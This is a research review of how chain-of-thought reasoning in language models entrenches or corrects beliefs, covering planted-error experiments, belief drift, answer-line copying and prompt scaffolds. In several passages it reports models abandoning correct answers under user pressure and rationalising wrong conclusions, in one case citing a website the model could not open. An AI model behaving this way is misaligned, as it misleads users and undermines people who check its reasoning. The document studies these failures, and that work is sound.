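He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on three tasks: forecasting events, judging opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and deciding from a paper's reviews whether a conference should accept it. In some prompts they told the model to consider that it might be wrong, and in others to argue only for its existing belief. The table gives the average score per step of a chain of thought, calculated from the six models' published scores.

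| Task | No instruction | Told to doubt its belief | Told to defend its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Paper reviews | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt, 48 had a positive score that differed significantly from zero. Telling the models to doubt their beliefs made little difference except in forecasting. On paper reviews, telling them to defend their beliefs removed the drift on average, because three models had negative scores. This may be because a model told to defend its beliefs states a strong view straight away and has little room to become more confident. If so, a low score does not always mean open-minded reasoning.

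DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the six models trained with reinforcement learning for long reasoning, drifted significantly less than the others. One model is too few to show that the training caused the difference, and He and colleagues say they did not study such models systematically.

The measurements come from GPT-4o, which read each chain step by step and gave its own probability for the claim as "an independent third-party observer". The score measures how the reasoning would affect a reader's belief in the claim, which may differ from the probability the reasoning model itself would give. Two people who rated samples of about 20 problems each mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

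In forecasting, combinations with more drift were less accurate. Those with a drift score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, while those with a drift score of about 0.04 did worse than that baseline. This supports the view that the drift was unjustified and not just a correction of overly cautious initial estimates. He and colleagues did not find the same link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as a standard. They also found that reasoning moved beliefs towards the correct answer slightly more than away from it, so the models could drift predictably and still benefit a little from reasoning.

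### Thinking longer about facts

Factual recall is a hard case for long reasoning because a model can't calculate a fact it doesn't know. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions and varied how long the models reasoned. The models could not search for information, and most were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say that they didn't know.

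Longer reasoning changed accuracy little for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its score almost didn't change. Wrong answers, however, often became more common. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

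The increase came mainly from questions the models had previously declined. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers replaced a refusal, so longer reasoning rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With more reasoning effort, Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers fell by 4.4 percentage points, and it declined 93.1% of the questions it no longer got wrong. Longer reasoning thus made some models more willing to answer and Grok-3 mini less willing, without giving them much more knowledge.

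Zhao and colleagues also read reasoning chains by gpt-oss-20b and found signs of confirmation bias. In one chain, the model moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and supported the wrong date by citing a list on a website it could not open. Ding and colleagues describe the same kind of elaboration. The chain ended with an answer, whereas a shorter one had ended with "I don't know".

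They add that wrong answers appeared earlier, as a share of the chain's length, in longer chains. On SimpleQA, the final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long. If the sampled chains grew by the same factor, the model would have written about three times as many tokens before first proposing the wrong answer at high effort, and also much more after it.

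Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a result from information theory. Let c be the question, A its correct answer, p̂ the trained model, T the text the model writes and R̂ its final answer. Then

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c),

where I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The model produces the text, and the answer comes from the text, so neither can contain more information about A than the model already has. If nothing in the training data revealed a stranger's birthday, no amount of reasoning will recover it.

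The limit applies only to missing information. In the kiwi problem, everything needed to reject the subtraction is in the question, so further reasoning can use it. Zhao and colleagues tested this distinction with GPT-5-mini on 200 questions about obscure facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its rate of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, more reasoning did not change its accuracy and raised its rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

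GPT-5 was also much more accurate with some reasoning than with almost none. It answered 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly at its minimal setting and 41.4% at low effort, where it wrote an average of 477 reasoning tokens. On FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came early, and the risk of defending a guess grew as the improvement ran out. Zhao and colleagues cite another 2025 paper, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by Aryo Gema and colleagues, as evidence that longer reasoning may reinforce problematic patterns.

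The effect of extra tokens also depends on how they are used. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write 15 separate chains and took a majority vote, its wrong answers fell by 8 points compared with a single chain, whereas extending one chain had raised them by more than 15. This fits entrenchment, because no separate chain could build on another's mistakes. But most of the improvement came from declining to answer, so the voting rule itself may explain it.

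### A wrong answer from the user

If written reasons entrench a belief, they should also protect a correct one. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They asked five models questions about images, covering clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and then had a user assert a wrong answer.

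In one version, the user's claim came with the question. In the other, the model wrote its own correct reasoning and answer before the user made the claim and asked it to reconsider. The table shows how often each model switched to the user's answer, averaged over five ways of making the claim.

| Model | Claim made with the question | Claim made after a correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
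| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Only Grok was much more resistant when its correct reasoning was already in the text. Claude and Gemini gave way more often. Writing down the reasons for a belief therefore does not reliably make a model keep it. The comparison is confounded, because a request to reconsider suggests that the first answer was wrong, which may have outweighed any protection from the earlier reasoning.

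The type of question mattered a great deal. On yes-or-no questions about pathology slides, Claude gave way to the user in its reasoning in 76.4% of cases when the user's claim came with the question, and in 95.7% when it came after Claude had answered correctly. Across the other three sets of questions, the models as a group resisted the claim better when it came after a correct reply. Plainly stating the wrong answer also swayed the models more, on average, than appealing to authority or to other people's opinions, so they were not simply responding to stronger evidence.

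Islam and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the length of the reasoning chain and whether the model switched to the user's answer, and the direction of the correlation differed between models.

The researchers then tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning. When a model had accepted the user's claim in all five forms, they replaced its chain of reasoning with the correct one it had written without pressure. The claim stayed in the prompt, and the model wrote only a new final answer. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on the mathematical questions, but in only 31.4% on the pathology questions. The test covered only the three models whose chains the researchers could replace.

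This is strong evidence that a chain can change the answer, at least where the answer takes several steps to derive, but weaker evidence that the original chain was why the model kept its wrong answer. The replacement added correct reasoning as well as removing the faulty reasoning, and a model might follow a correct chain even if the faulty one had no effect.

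## What happens when a wrong step is planted in the chain

Islam and colleagues replaced a faulty chain with a correct one. Other researchers start with a correct chain, alter one step to make it wrong or add a wrong one, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. The wrong step is a *planted error*, and *recovery* means reaching the correct answer while the error remains in the text. Comparing the final answer with the one from the unaltered run tests the second premise, dependence. Uptake is the same in every chain, though the model did not make the error itself.

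In the kiwi problem, the experimenter could stop a correct chain after "2 × 44 = 88", add "Five of these are small, so only 83 count", and let the model finish. If it answers 185, it has followed the planted step. If it answers 190, it has recovered, either by writing that small kiwis still count or by using 88 without comment. If it used 88 without comment, its answer may never have depended on the planted sentence.

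### The first planted errors

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model, now obsolete, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of reasoning averaged four sentences. A second model rewrote one sentence of each chain to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

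In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and correctly reached 7.2%. When the planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues note that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, but here the nearest was 7.2%, the right answer. On multiple-choice questions, a model can therefore reason from a planted error and still choose the right answer, which makes it seem to have ignored the error.

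The last column of the table is roughly the share of answers that a mistake changed, averaged over its possible positions in the chain.

| Questions | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.23 |
| MMLU (general and professional knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 0.21 |
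| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended most on the chain in algebra, where it did badly without one, and least in easy science, where it didn't need one. But a model can also depend on a chain that doesn't help it. Mistakes in the chain still changed many answers on the logic questions, where using a chain barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag, where it lowered accuracy.

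Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with a chain than without one. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often with larger models and easier sums. These results suggest that a model depends most on its chain when the task is hard for that model.

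### Easy and hard tasks

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) collected questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, planted one error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, and let the model continue. Without planted errors, the main model, Gemma-2-9B from 2024, solved 86.5% of the GSM8K school maths problems, 74.8% of the MMLU knowledge questions and 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows how often each model followed the planted error to a wrong answer.

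| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, planted errors did more damage on harder tasks. But the errors in GSM8K changed a number or an operation, while those in the other tasks were mostly false statements in words, so Jia and Mu tried both kinds on both an easy and a hard task. With changed numbers, Gemma followed 3.9% of errors on GSM8K and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. With false statements, it followed 6.5% and 18.6%.

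In a statistical model of all the Gemma results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. The kind of error mattered much more on multi-step arithmetic, where it changed the rate by 46 points, but those problems made up only a small part of the data. A wrong number probably does more damage there because the next step has to calculate with it.

Besides difficulty, luck could help explain the pattern. A correct answer to a hard question is more likely to be a lucky one, and almost any change to the chain could make the model answer wrongly. Testing a harmless edit of the same length would show how much of the effect this explains. However, Jia and Mu report that failed continuations reused more of the planted words than continuations that ignored the error, so the content of the planted step had some influence.

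The scoring exaggerated the contrast too. Human annotators checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. In many of the mislabelled cases, Gemma had reached the right answer in a form the scoring software missed. The annotators' figures were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the order of the three sets stayed the same. The strongest evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where all questions have four options and the planted errors are of the same kinds. Gemma followed 7.5% of the planted errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

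Most of Gemma's recoveries on GSM8K were silent. The model continued as if the planted step weren't there, and openly corrected the error in only 1.6% of cases. Elsewhere, silent and open recoveries were hard to tell apart. The silent share of all recoveries ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions to the AI judge. The two human annotators classed many of the supposed corrections as silent, so the lower figures are probably too low.

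The third model in the table learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and it followed far fewer errors. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking. However, they planted the errors in steps after the model's thinking phase. If the model could still read that phase, it had a complete, correct solution to refer to. They also kept only the model's longer answers, which changed the mix of questions.

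Across all tasks, Gemma followed early errors more often (33.5%) than those in the middle (27.4%) or late in the chain (22.5%). The rate also rose with the number of steps remaining, from 19.7% with one or two to 41.0% with nine or more, although more steps might have given the model more chances to notice the mistake. Entrenchment would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary error propagation, because more of the solution depends on an early step. Harder problems also need longer chains, and late in a chain the correct result may already be in the text.

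### Recognising a bad start and recovering from it

A model can only correct an error that it is able to recognise. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested the two abilities separately in five reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They wrote or collected four kinds of unhelpful text:

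- *Uninformative*: filler such as "let me break this down", with no content.
- *Irrelevant*: reasoning about a completely different question.
- *Misdirecting*: reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question.
- *Incorrect*: reasoning about the right question that contains mistakes and ends in a wrong answer.

In the recognition test, each model read a question and a piece of text and judged whether the text was helpful. Larger models recognised irrelevant text almost perfectly, but all the models were poor at recognising incorrect reasoning, and did worse at this than at solving the questions.

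For the recovery test, Yang and colleagues placed the same text at the start of the model's own thinking and let the model continue. The questions came from competition mathematics, science and programming, and the models solved more than 70% of them on average without the inserted text. Every kind of inserted text lowered accuracy, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. The models continued irrelevant reasoning even though they could easily identify it as irrelevant when asked.

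The comparison is somewhat unfair to the recovery test, because the recognition prompt included guidance on what to look for, such as whether the text had solved the given question or a different one. A model that is solving a problem has to think of that check itself.

Unexpectedly, when the planted text was only the first 10% of an irrelevant chain, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 times as high as the 70-billion one. In two other families of reasoning models, larger models also did no better or did worse. Larger models more readily continued in the direction of the planted text.

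Yang and colleagues read 30 recoveries and 30 failures by the largest model. In 16 of the recoveries, the model identified that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it returned to the right question only when writing its reply, and the other 5 were lucky guesses. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the irrelevant reasoning. In 29 of the failures, it expressed doubt at least once and checked a step, but only within the reasoning already in the text. Ding and colleagues reported a similar pattern, in which models questioned a wrong belief but kept it.

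An instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" directly after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting text, but accuracy on those two kinds still reached at most about half its normal level.

### One wrong step in the model's own chain

A whole page of someone else's reasoning is an extreme intervention. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made smaller changes to chains that the models had written themselves. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. At five points between 10% and 90% of the way through each chain, they made one of seven changes:

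- two harmless ones: a correct step by another model, or a paraphrase of the chain so far
- two kinds of noise: random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia
- three misleading ones: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of an unrelated chain

The model then continued eight times from each altered chain, and a problem counted as a success if at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models recovered from nearly every change, and larger models generally did better. Early changes did more harm than late ones, as in Jia and Mu's experiment.

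The models usually reacted in writing to the changes. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, one wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the equation. In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply after noise or a misleading step and returned to normal within about five sentences.

The paraphrase, though harmless in content, lowered accuracy most consistently. It removed many of the model's expressions of doubt, and the model then continued in the same more confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased an early part of the chain, four models wrote chains about 60% shorter than before. They conclude that doubt is important for recovery. But the paraphrase replaced the model's whole chain up to that point, while the other changes affected a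 single step, so the loss of doubt may not explain all of the drop in accuracy.

The high recovery rates need qualification. The researchers kept only problems that all nine models had solved, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that planted errors do least damage on problems a model finds easy. Some of the planted errors may also not have been errors. In the printed example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times that number. The step labelled as wrong correctly says that the new number is 500 plus the original, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original. If the model that was meant to write wrong steps often wrote correct ones instead, the recovery rate for wrong steps is too high.

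These differences help to explain why Yang and colleagues found poor recovery and von Recum and colleagues found good recovery. The planted text was the only reasoning the model had in the first study, whereas the model in the second usually had several correct steps of its own to return to. The results were closer where the two setups were most alike. When von Recum and colleagues planted the opening of an unrelated chain early in a logic problem, adding the word "Wait" raised the success rate by 20.5 points on average, so the average rate without it was at most 79.5%, well short of near-perfect.

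They also had one model continue another's altered chain. QwQ-32B succeeded on 99.3% of problems when continuing its own chains and 97.1% when continuing the smallest model's. The smallest model succeeded on 65.3% with its own chains and 67.1% with QwQ-32B's. At least on these problems, recovery depended much more on which model continued the chain than on which one had written it. This makes it less of a concern that planted errors come from outside the model.

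### The answer line

Many chains end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". If an experimenter changes the last steps of such a chain, the model may give a wrong answer because it copies that sentence, not because it relies on the reasoning. Garcia (2026) tested this in *The Last Word Often Wins* with finished solutions to GSM8K problems. The model read a solution and gave an answer without writing further steps.

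Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, was right 97% of the time with intact solutions. Garcia then corrupted one third of the steps, for instance by adding 1 to each number. Corrupting the first or middle third did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the last third reduced it to 21%. Most of that loss appears to come from corrupting the answer line rather than the reasoning. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

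The next table shows the same model's accuracy when the steps and the answer line were right or wrong independently.

| Steps | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

The steps hardly affected accuracy when the answer line was correct. When it was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, and from 5% to 35% in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Sound reasoning therefore gives some protection against a wrong conclusion, though both models still usually answered incorrectly.

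The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when it came in a header above the question. In a separate run with a stronger closing line, the same model followed the wrong answer every time. Larger models followed the wrong answer line less often. Two models with 14 billion parameters did so 30% and 48% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. Results from small models may therefore be a poor guide to how large ones behave here.

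This confound weakens several conclusions from earlier experiments in which a model read a finished chain:

- He, Fan and colleagues found that shuffling a chain's sentences did not lower accuracy. If one sentence stated the answer, the model could copy it, whatever the order of the rest.
- Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the chain. Part of that influence may have passed through the stated answer and not through the reasons.
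- Islam and colleagues restored many correct answers by replacing the chain. The replacement may have worked because it named the right answer.

The substitution test by Cox and colleagues has the same weakness, as it doesn't show whether a model relied on the false reasoning or just adopted its conclusion. They replaced a correct chain with one containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the questions about anachronisms, this changed more than half of the answers in each of the five models, although the models scored almost as well on these questions without a chain as with one. A bad chain can evidently change an answer even when the model can reach it without a chain.

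Copying a planted answer is less likely to explain the results when the model continues after the planted error, because it has to write its own conclusion. Most of the results of Jia and Mu and of von Recum and colleagues come from experiments of this kind. Lanham and colleagues sometimes planted the mistake in the last sentence, where it could be a wrong answer line. The full-length texts in Yang and colleagues' study usually ended with an answer, so copying may explain part of the harm from those texts. It can't explain the harm from the short irrelevant fragments, which stopped long before any conclusion.

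Garcia also tested whether models settle on an answer early in a written solution. Two Qwen models wrote solutions to 200 problems, and Garcia interrupted them after each step to ask for the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model was right on 2% of problems after the first step, 14% after the second and 56% at the end. The number of correct answers after one step was 3.5% of the final number for this model and 4.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

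These figures don't necessarily contradict the evidence that probes can read some answers before the chain begins, because the tasks were different. A model can reach a yes-or-no judgement before writing any steps, but it usually can't finish a sum with several operations that early. The test also counts only correct final answers. In the kiwi problem, a model could be committed from the start to subtracting five and still be unable to give the total of 185 until it had done the arithmetic.

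### What dependence costs

A chain can improve an answer only if the answer depends on it, and the same dependence lets a false step do damage. A rough calculation shows when the damage outweighs the benefit. Let b be the accuracy without a chain and a the accuracy with one. Suppose that a share m of chains contains one extra mistake, and that each such mistake spoils a share s of the answers that would have been right. The chain is still worth writing if

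a(1 − ms) > b,

which means that m must be less than

(a − b) / (as).

We can estimate s as the share of answers that a mistake changed in Lanham and colleagues' experiment, ignoring the few wrong answers that a mistake corrected. Extra mistakes would then cancel the benefit of the chain if they occurred in about 69% of chains for the algebra problems, 25% for the knowledge questions and 8% for the logic questions. Mistakes changed answers most often on the algebra problems, but the chain also helped most there, so more chains could contain mistakes before direct answering became the better choice.

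The worst case is when the model relies on its chain of reasoning but gets no accuracy benefit from it. On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy even without planted mistakes, and planting a mistake in it still changed many answers. The results on the anachronism questions were similar.

Making the answer less dependent on the chain would reduce this risk, but it would also give up the chain's benefit on problems the model can't solve in one pass. Better recovery lowers s and keeps that benefit. The strongest reasoning models in von Recum and colleagues' experiment seem to have done this on problems within their ability, but with longer chains. After a wrong step, most models wrote chains 9% to 32% longer than the originals, and one wrote nearly five times as much.

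Jia and Mu point out that on easy tasks, a false step in the chain may not affect the answer, so it raises a false alarm for people who monitor the model by reading its chain. On hard tasks, the chain is more informative, but the model is also more likely to act on the error before anyone intervenes.

### Several errors in one chain

If entrenchment occurs, recovering from an error should become harder as the text supporting it grows. In the planted-error experiment closest to testing this, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps into chains for logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models.

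| Model | One wrong step | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

Accuracy fell as errors accumulated, but the decline did not accelerate. In the smallest model, the second wrong step lowered accuracy by 11.4 points and the fifth by 1.6. If each error made the next one harder to reject, later errors should have lowered accuracy more. The selection effect could hide such a trend, however, because the first errors make the model fail the most vulnerable problems, leaving mostly resistant ones for later errors to affect. The later steps also introduced new errors rather than arguing for the first. A direct test would need to plant a single wrong step and vary the arguments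 given for it.

A model's own mistakes may accumulate differently over a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a "self-conditioning" effect, in which a model becomes more likely to make new errors when its context contains its past ones. Prompting the model to verify its work did not fully remove the effect. Limiting the context to the most recent turns helped more. With fewer old errors in its context, Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer.

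This remedy was possible because each turn of the task needed only the latest result. In the kiwi problem, deleting the earlier steps would also delete the 88. A shorter context may also help simply because the model has less text to read. And a model that makes new errors after old ones is not necessarily defending the old ones.

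## How the form of the prompt changes the outcome

Planted errors show how a model handles a wrong step, but not whether a scaffold makes the model more likely to write one or less likely to drop it. To test this, researchers have to keep the problem fixed and change the form of the prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) did this with a question that had spread on social media that February. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there, and the distance acts as the spurious clause.

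### STAR and the car wash

Jo, an independent researcher, tested the question on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six prompts, running each 20 times. The scaffold was STAR, a job-interview preparation format in which the model fills in four fields in order: Situation, Task (what needs to be accomplished), Action and Result. Other parts of the prompts gave the model the role of an expert adviser, a profile of the user that placed her Honda Civic in the driveway, or background such as a recent road trip.

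When the model didn't clearly recommend driving, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The counts in the table are calculated from the correction percentages Jo reports.

| Prompt | Right at first | Corrected after the challenge | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and profile | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 | 20 of 20 |
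| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, profile and background | 20 of 20 | none needed | 20 of 20 |

Adding STAR to the role raised the share of correct first answers from 0% to 85%. Adding the profile, which stated where the car was, raised it only to 30%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but with only 20 runs, the true rate for STAR could be from about 62% to 97%.

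The model corrected 53 of its 54 wrong answers without STAR, but only 2 of 4 with it. Structured answers were harder to correct in this sample, which is consistent with entrenchment. Jo calls this the "recovery paradox" and suggests that the model would have had to contradict a complete argument it had just written. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the model took almost as long to answer with the role alone as with STAR (medians of 7.6 and 7.9 seconds), and it corrected all 20 of its wrong role-only answers.

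Four wrong answers are far too few to support a conclusion, and the selection effect applies here too. STAR had already prevented most of the errors, so the four that remained came from runs where it hadn't helped. Counting all runs avoids this problem and shows that the prompts did equally well, with 19 or 20 right in the end. Jo also concedes that the challenge was leading. It practically gave away what the model had overlooked. A neutral "Are you sure?" would have better tested whether the model could find its own mistake.

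Jo sorted the wrong answers into three types. In about 70%, the model considered only the distance. In about 20%, it added reasons for walking, such as saving fuel or protecting the environment. In the remaining 10%, it noted that the car had to be at the car wash and recommended walking anyway. One such reply included the words "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive".

About 12 of the 58 wrong answers must have included added reasons, which makes them examples of elaboration. The model failed to correct only three answers in total, so it must have corrected most of those it had defended. A model can evidently give reasons for an error and still correct it when someone points out the problem.

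### The same scaffold in a longer prompt

In March 2026 Jo followed this up in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt containing STAR, the model answered correctly in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a repeat. Jo didn't test the new model without STAR, so it isn't clear how much STAR contributed.

Jo then put STAR into the working prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching system that Jo helps to develop. This prompt has more than 60 lines. The model was right in 0 of 20 runs when the prompt included one job candidate's profile, and in 6 of 20 when it included another candidate's.

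Jo attributes the failure to the order of the output. The longer prompt includes instructions such as "Lead with specifics, not generalities", which may cause the model to state its conclusion before it fills in the STAR fields. But the printed prompt never tells the model to answer first, and it differs from the short one in many other ways, including casting the model as a job candidate, asking for 30 to 60 words in most answers, and setting several rules about quoting exact numbers. The word limit alone could keep the model from working through four fields. Jo didn't test the order separately from these differences, and proposes moving STAR to different positions in the prompt as future work.

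The scaffold's wording is unlikely to be the cause, because the Task field in the longer prompt must also include the "goal or constraint", which should have made the need for the car easier to notice.

The six correct answers are also weaker evidence of good reasoning than they appear. Under that profile, the model mentioned the need for the car in seven runs but recommended driving in only two of them. In the other four runs in which it correctly recommended driving, the scoring software found no sign that the model had noticed why driving was necessary.

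Both studies are small and have the same author. They test one question on two models from the same company, and the March study ran with the model's extended thinking turned off. Neither shows how a model that thinks before it replies would respond to the same change in the prompt.

### Goal first or answer first

The order of the fields could still matter, for the reason Jo gives. In the following invented model response, the goal comes before the answer.

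> Situation: The car is at home, 100 metres from the car wash.
> Task: Get the car to the car wash.
> Action: Drive it there.
> Result: The car is where it can be washed.
> Answer: Drive.

In the next one, also invented, the model answers first.

> Answer: Walk.
> Situation: The car wash is only 100 metres away.
> Task: Get there quickly and cheaply.
> Action: Walk, which takes about a minute.
> Result: You save fuel and avoid parking.

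In the goal-first response, the model states the requirement in the Task field before it chooses, so walking would contradict a sentence it has just written. In the answer-first response, the model has already written "Walk" when it reaches the Task field. A goal that concerns only the person fits that answer better, and the model uses the same four fields to defend it.

The two orders correspond to two ways of writing the probability of a goal G and an answer A, given the question x:

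goal first: P(G | x) × P(A | x, G)

answer first: P(A | x) × P(G | x, A).

These products are equal for a fixed joint distribution, but a language model computes each factor separately. If the answer comes first, the model must compute P(A | x) without having written down the goal.

In the 20 February runs with the role and STAR, the goal stated in the Task field was mainly about moving the car in all 17 correct runs and about the person in all 3 wrong runs. The 85% accuracy is therefore also the share of runs in which the model stated the right goal. This doesn't prove that the stated goal caused the answer, since an early leaning towards walking could have produced both the wrong goal and the wrong answer. To test this, an experimenter could write each version of the Task field into the response and let the model continue.

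Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured what an answer depends on when the model writes nothing before it. They made seven open models choose immediately after the question and calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They repeated this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If a model had treated the need for the car as decisive, s would have been negative at every distance to the car wash.

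The curve for the car wash had nearly the same shape as the curve for the coffee shop, but was lower. The need for the car made walking less likely without ruling it out. Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but mainly because it only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

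This helps to explain why an answer given first can be wrong, but a response doesn't always defend a wrong first answer. In a manual test outside the scored runs, Jo got a response that began "Short answer: Walk" and then went through the STAR fields. Under Action, it recommended walking there first "to confirm" and then driving the car over, and under Result, it claimed that no fuel would be wasted. It then said that the car had to be there and ended by telling the user to drive.

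Jo describes the fields as post-hoc rationalisation. That fits the odd suggestion to walk there first, but the response later corrects its opening line. The wrong opening still affects anyone who stops reading there and software that takes the first answer it finds. Jo cites *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024), which found that strict output formats lowered reasoning performance by 10% to 30%, possibly because a form can require the model to fill in the answer before it has finished reasoning.

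### A gift card from the car wash

STAR may also have succeeded because the scaffold made the model favour driving in general, without making it identify why the car was needed. Li and colleagues point out that a single question can't distinguish these explanations. If the user wants only to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the right choice, and only a model that accounts for the purpose of the trip will switch to it. Jo didn't ask a question of this kind.

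Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp in a question about carrying something. Human raters confirmed that the edit reversed the better choice. If p₁ is how often a model makes the cautious choice when the hidden requirement applies, and p₂ is how often it does so when the requirement is absent, then its *selectivity* is

S = p₁ − p₂.

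A model that always chooses to drive has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 1, so its selectivity S is 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Jo's first study, had p₁ = 0.94 and p₂ = 0.23, so its selectivity was 0.71. The human raters' selectivity was 0.87. All ten models applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 percentage points on a broader set of questions where the requirement always applied, but didn't improve its selectivity on the pairs (a change of −0.04). The prompt may have made the model more cautious without helping it recognise when caution was needed.

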